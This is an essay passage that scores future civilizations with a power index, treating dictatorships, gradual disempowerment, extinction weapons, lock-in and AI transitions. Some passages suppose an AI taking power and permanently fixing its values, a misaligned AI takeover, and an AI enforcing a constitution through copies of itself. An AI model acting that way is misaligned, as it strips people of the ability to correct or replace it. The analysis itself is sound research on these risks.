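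One candidate ranking that the proof excludes is an index that takes the highest probability with which an agent can land in each possible set of outcomes and averages these probabilities. In the six-outcome model, it gives the Earthbound civilization 0.88 and the risky one 0.89, but it can rank them only because it amounts to choosing a goal distribution, in which a coin toss gives each outcome a score of 0 or 1. The incompleteness matters less for very powerful agents. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would rank at least as high as any other for every goal, and one that came close would do nearly as well.

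### Rulers with fixed values

The six-outcome model covers only the joint score. Harder cases also need a score for each person. The cases below use Heitzig and Potham's formula with ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, and dead people score 0 bits.

Suppose an AI with excellent values takes power and permanently fixes those values. If the analyst treats the AI as part of people's surroundings, people can reach only one outcome. With random goals, their joint score is 0.50, the same as for extinction, which is absurd as a judgement of how good the two futures are. Using goals that people might reasonably hold instead of random ones can break the tie. If the AI's world is ideal by goals with 60 percent of the weight and scores 0.5 by the rest, the joint score is 0.80.

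A low joint score is still defensible because people have often been wrong about the ideal society. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* notes that past generations were confident in utopias whose faults seemed obvious to their descendants. People under a fixed ruler might discover such a fault and be unable to correct it.

The same ruler may do very well if power is scored person by person. Suppose the AI fixes the constitution but lets each citizen choose among 1,024 ways of life, which gives everyone 10 bits. In a self-governing society of a million people with half as many ways of life to choose from, each person has 9 bits. A single vote adds almost nothing because it rarely decides anything. The society under the AI therefore scores higher per person. A defender of this ranking can say that most of what people want concerns their own lives,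 and that a vote with no effect is a poor substitute for control over those lives.

Both scores would change if the ruler gave way whenever people asked. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings by speaking up. Each has absolute power without reducing anyone else's. But once people want different things and won't give way, power becomes at least partly a contest, and a ruler who grants requests has to decide whose to grant.

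Now suppose the ruler is a human dictator with advanced technology who governs for personal benefit. The joint score is still 0.86, the same as for a free society with equal technology, but the person-by-person score, P, is close to that of extinction. In a population of ten where the dictator can choose among all six outcomes and the other nine people can choose nothing, P is −3.20. It would be −3.32 if all ten were dead and −2.32 if each had 1 bit.

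Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how such a regime could last. Stalin might have uploaded his mind, or trained an AI to imitate him, and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. A later dictator could design citizens who sincerely endorse the regime, and would then not need to watch them. Having what they want does not raise these citizens' person-by-person score, because the score also depends on what would happen if they wanted something else.

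The joint score is much harder to accept for this society, because it implies that a government of Stalins could hold free elections. The best argument for the score is that other people could use the society's machinery for other purposes. Someone who wants to know what the country could accomplish if liberated, or how much damage its dictator could do to a neighbour, needs a number that does not depend on what the dictator currently intends.

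### Losing control gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the systems that run society through incremental AI progress and ordinary incentives alone, without any hostile AI or sudden leap in ability. The result could be an existential catastrophe.

Suppose that people with advanced technology depend on AI-run institutions that follow their instructions with probability q and otherwise bring about some outcome of their own. With random goals, the joint score is 0.86q + 0.50(1 − q). This equals the Earthbound civilization's 0.75 when q is about 0.7, so people could lose nearly a third of their control and still score higher than before they had the technology. *Gradual disempowerment* scenarios usually assume that this technology keeps improving, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes.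 If progress stalled, further loss of control would lower the score because no new gains would offset it.

The calculation also assumes that people can no longer take back control. As long as they could all stop using the AI systems tomorrow, stopping is a joint policy available to them, so the joint score stays at 0.86 no matter how little influence they have in practice. A decline that takes decades therefore shows up as a sudden drop when withdrawal becomes impossible. One defense of this is that nothing is lost for good until then.

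A person-by-person score can rise as people lose public influence, so it may not fall any earlier. Someone with a thousand private choices and a one-in-a-million chance of deciding any public question scores 9.97 bits, almost all of them from the private choices. If AI doubles the private choices and takes away the public influence, the score rises to 10.97 bits. The loss barely affects the score because people hold most of their influence over society collectively, and each individual has very little to lose. An analyst could correct the score only by predicting that the institutions will later restrict people's private choices too.

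### The ability to end everything

In the six-outcome model, the Earthbound civilization cannot choose extinction. If it builds a device that would kill everyone, it gains a fourth outcome, and with random goals its joint score rises from 0.75 to 0.80. The device still raises the score if the chance of an accident is below 17 percent. If extinction scores 0 under every goal, the device adds nothing, and any risk of an accident lowers the score.

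The Earthbound civilization's score rose when it built the weapon partly because the list of outcomes wrongly left out extinction before that. A joint policy covers everyone, so a civilization could always end itself by having no more children, and a weapon only makes this faster. With that option counted, the Earthbound civilization scores 0.80 before it builds the weapon, which puts it above the risky advanced civilization, at 0.79, even when goals are random.

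On the person-by-person reading, a weapon in private hands adds an option, because no single person can end humanity by remaining childless. Suppose each of a million people is certain of achieving any of ten goals, which gives each person 3.32 bits of power. Each then acquires a pathogen that could kill everyone, and has a one-in-ten-million chance of releasing it before the others achieve their goals, so the total risk is about 10 percent. Everyone can now achieve an eleventh goal, extinction, but their chances at the other ten fall, and each person's power drops to 3.20 bits. If the total risk were below about 5 percent, the pathogen would increase everyone's power.

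One good reason to count destructive ability is that it often comes with constructive ability. A rocket that can push an asteroid off a collision course can also push one onto one. Subtracting every dangerous use from a civilization's power would underestimate what it could do with the same tools.

### Options that nobody uses

Suppose an advanced civilization keeps all six outcomes within reach for a million years and never chooses any of them. Its joint score is 0.86 throughout, but the state in which it waits scores only 0.5 on average against a randomly chosen goal. The person-by-person score is also high if people hold back because they are content. Heitzig and Potham's model accounts for habit and social pressure, so the score falls if people hold back for those reasons.

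The usual defence of unused options is that someone wiser may use them later. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* examines this defence for the decision whether to settle space. Leaving the choice to descendants helps only if they decide better than we would. They would need enough moral and factual insight, and they would have to act on it even against their own economic interests. They would also have to coordinate, since a single group could start settling space after the others had decided against it. The paper concludes that option value "doesn't help in the cases where it is most needed", because most of the expected harm comes from futures under indifferent or malicious agents, who would not use the option well.

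Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model estimates that the option to settle space is worth 0.07 when the 90 percent confidence interval for the value of the future runs from −0.9 to 0.9. If that value follows a bell curve around 0, a civilization certain to settle space only when doing so is good would gain 0.22 from the option. The joint score assumes that a civilization always chooses this well, so it would value the option at about three times what Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect people to get from it.

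### Humanity's potential

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord also judge a civilization's position by what it could still achieve. Bostrom's definition of existential risk, quoted in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), covers the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The definition includes a world in which a misaligned AI takes over and keeps a few humans alive, the way people keep giant pandas. The joint score would also fall in that world, since its people could no longer choose among lasting futures.

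This potential differs from an average over random goals because it counts only desirable development. A civilization locked into one excellent outcome has lost none of this potential, but its joint score over random goals is 0.50. Potential is closer to attainable utility for the one right goal. If nobody knows which goal is right, the expected potential is the average attainable utility across goals, with each goal weighted by the credence that it is the right one.

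Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* likewise defines existential risk as the risk of irrevocably destroying humanity's long-term potential. But it compares ways of changing the future by the value humanity would actually achieve, measured as the area under a curve of value over time. A civilization that never used its options could therefore keep its potential and still have a small area. How long a civilization lasts also matters more in Ord's framework than in POWER, because Ord rejects discounting. If two civilizations are equally good while they last, one that survives for a million years has 1,000 times the value of one that survives for a thousand. If every goal scores 1 until extinction and 0 afterwards, POWER at a yearly γ of 0.99999 gives the longer-lived civilization only about 100 times the score of the other.

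Bostrom proposed as a rule of thumb that people acting for the impartial good should maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Forethought objects with an example in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to 0, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and lower the value of civilization by 5 percent at all future times. Following Bostrom's rule would mean choosing the government, even though expected value is 0.95 with it and 0.99 without it, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the undiminished future is 1.

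The index is often higher with the government too. Suppose that without it, the nations could choose among 99 permanent outcomes, with extinction at 0 and uniform scores for the rest. The joint score is higher with the government as long as it leaves at least 50 of those outcomes. For the person-by-person score, suppose everyone has 100 options and the danger comes before they choose. If the formula's other parameters are 1 and all the weight is on the moment of choice, the government raises the score as long as everyone keeps at least 51 options. Either score can therefore be higher with the government even if people lose almost half their options to avoid a 1 percent risk.

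### Two meanings of lock-in

The index and most writing on lock-in differ on cases where people can still change course but never will. Forethought prefers the definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022). Under that definition, a feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. Forethought rejects defining lock-in as a state that society cannot leave, because that omits rulers who could change their society and choose not to.

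A civilization can meet either definition without meeting the other. If a dictator comes to power and everyone can predict the next million years, uncertainty about the future has fallen sharply, but the joint score hasn't changed. If a civilization can no longer achieve three outcomes that nobody expected it to choose, the joint score falls, but forecasts of its future stay the same.

One mechanism would satisfy both definitions. Forethought imagines a dominant power that trains an AI to enforce a constitution and gives it control of the police and army. The power stores copies of the AI in many places and periodically reloads the original to check that later versions still have the same aims. If nobody could disable the system, people would be neither able nor likely to change the constitution. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such institutions could pursue chosen values for millions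 of years, and plausibly trillions.

Forethought thinks that a group holding a star system might be able to defend it against far stronger attackers, because of the distances between stars. The first division of space could then last indefinitely, since no group could take another's stars. This would affect what people are likely to do but not the joint score, because all the groups together could still agree to redistribute everything.

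The Overcoming Bias blog post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* doubts that permanent lock-in is likely. It argues that one power with stable values would have to impose its will everywhere forever, and that this is remotely possible only if a single AI improves itself explosively. It adds that even a power that ruled Earth's civilization would have to compete with aliens in about a billion years. That makes little difference to a discounted index, because at a yearly γ of 0.99999, a loss of control lasting a billion years counts as permanent. The doubt that a single power could gain such control is more serious, but Forethought's cases of defended star systems and of treaties that AI systems enforce between countries don't require a single power.

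### Judging an AI transition

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying events that could force civilization onto one path, and preventing autocracy once AI is as capable as people. An analyst could use a fall in the joint score as a warning of such an event if people were about to lose their choices, but would also need the person-by-person score to detect an autocrat.

Forethought has a different test for a good transition, which it calls *viatopia*. A society passes if its expected value is at least half the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go from today. Keeping many futures possible is only one of the ingredients Forethought suggests, which also include low catastrophic risk, the motivation to reflect on values, and decision-making that tends to favor better arguments. Because the test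 depends on what people will probably do with their options, a society could fail despite keeping every option open, or pass after giving most of them up.

If goals are weighted by the credence that each is the right one and measured on a common scale, the index is an upper limit on a transition's expected value, because people cannot achieve more for the right goal than is attainable. For example, a transition that lowers the index to 0.3 can't have an expected value above 0.3. A low score is therefore a good reason to reject a transition, but a high score is weak evidence in its favour, because people may achieve much less than they could.

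Suppose one transition permanently installs an AI whose values have a 90 percent chance of being right, and the result is worth 1 if they are and 0 if they aren't. This transition's index and expected value are both 0.9. Another transition leaves every outcome open to people who will find and choose the right one with probability r, and otherwise end up with something worthless. Its expected value is r, so it is better only if r is above 0.9. But its index is 1 whatever r is, so it would rank first even if r were 0.01.
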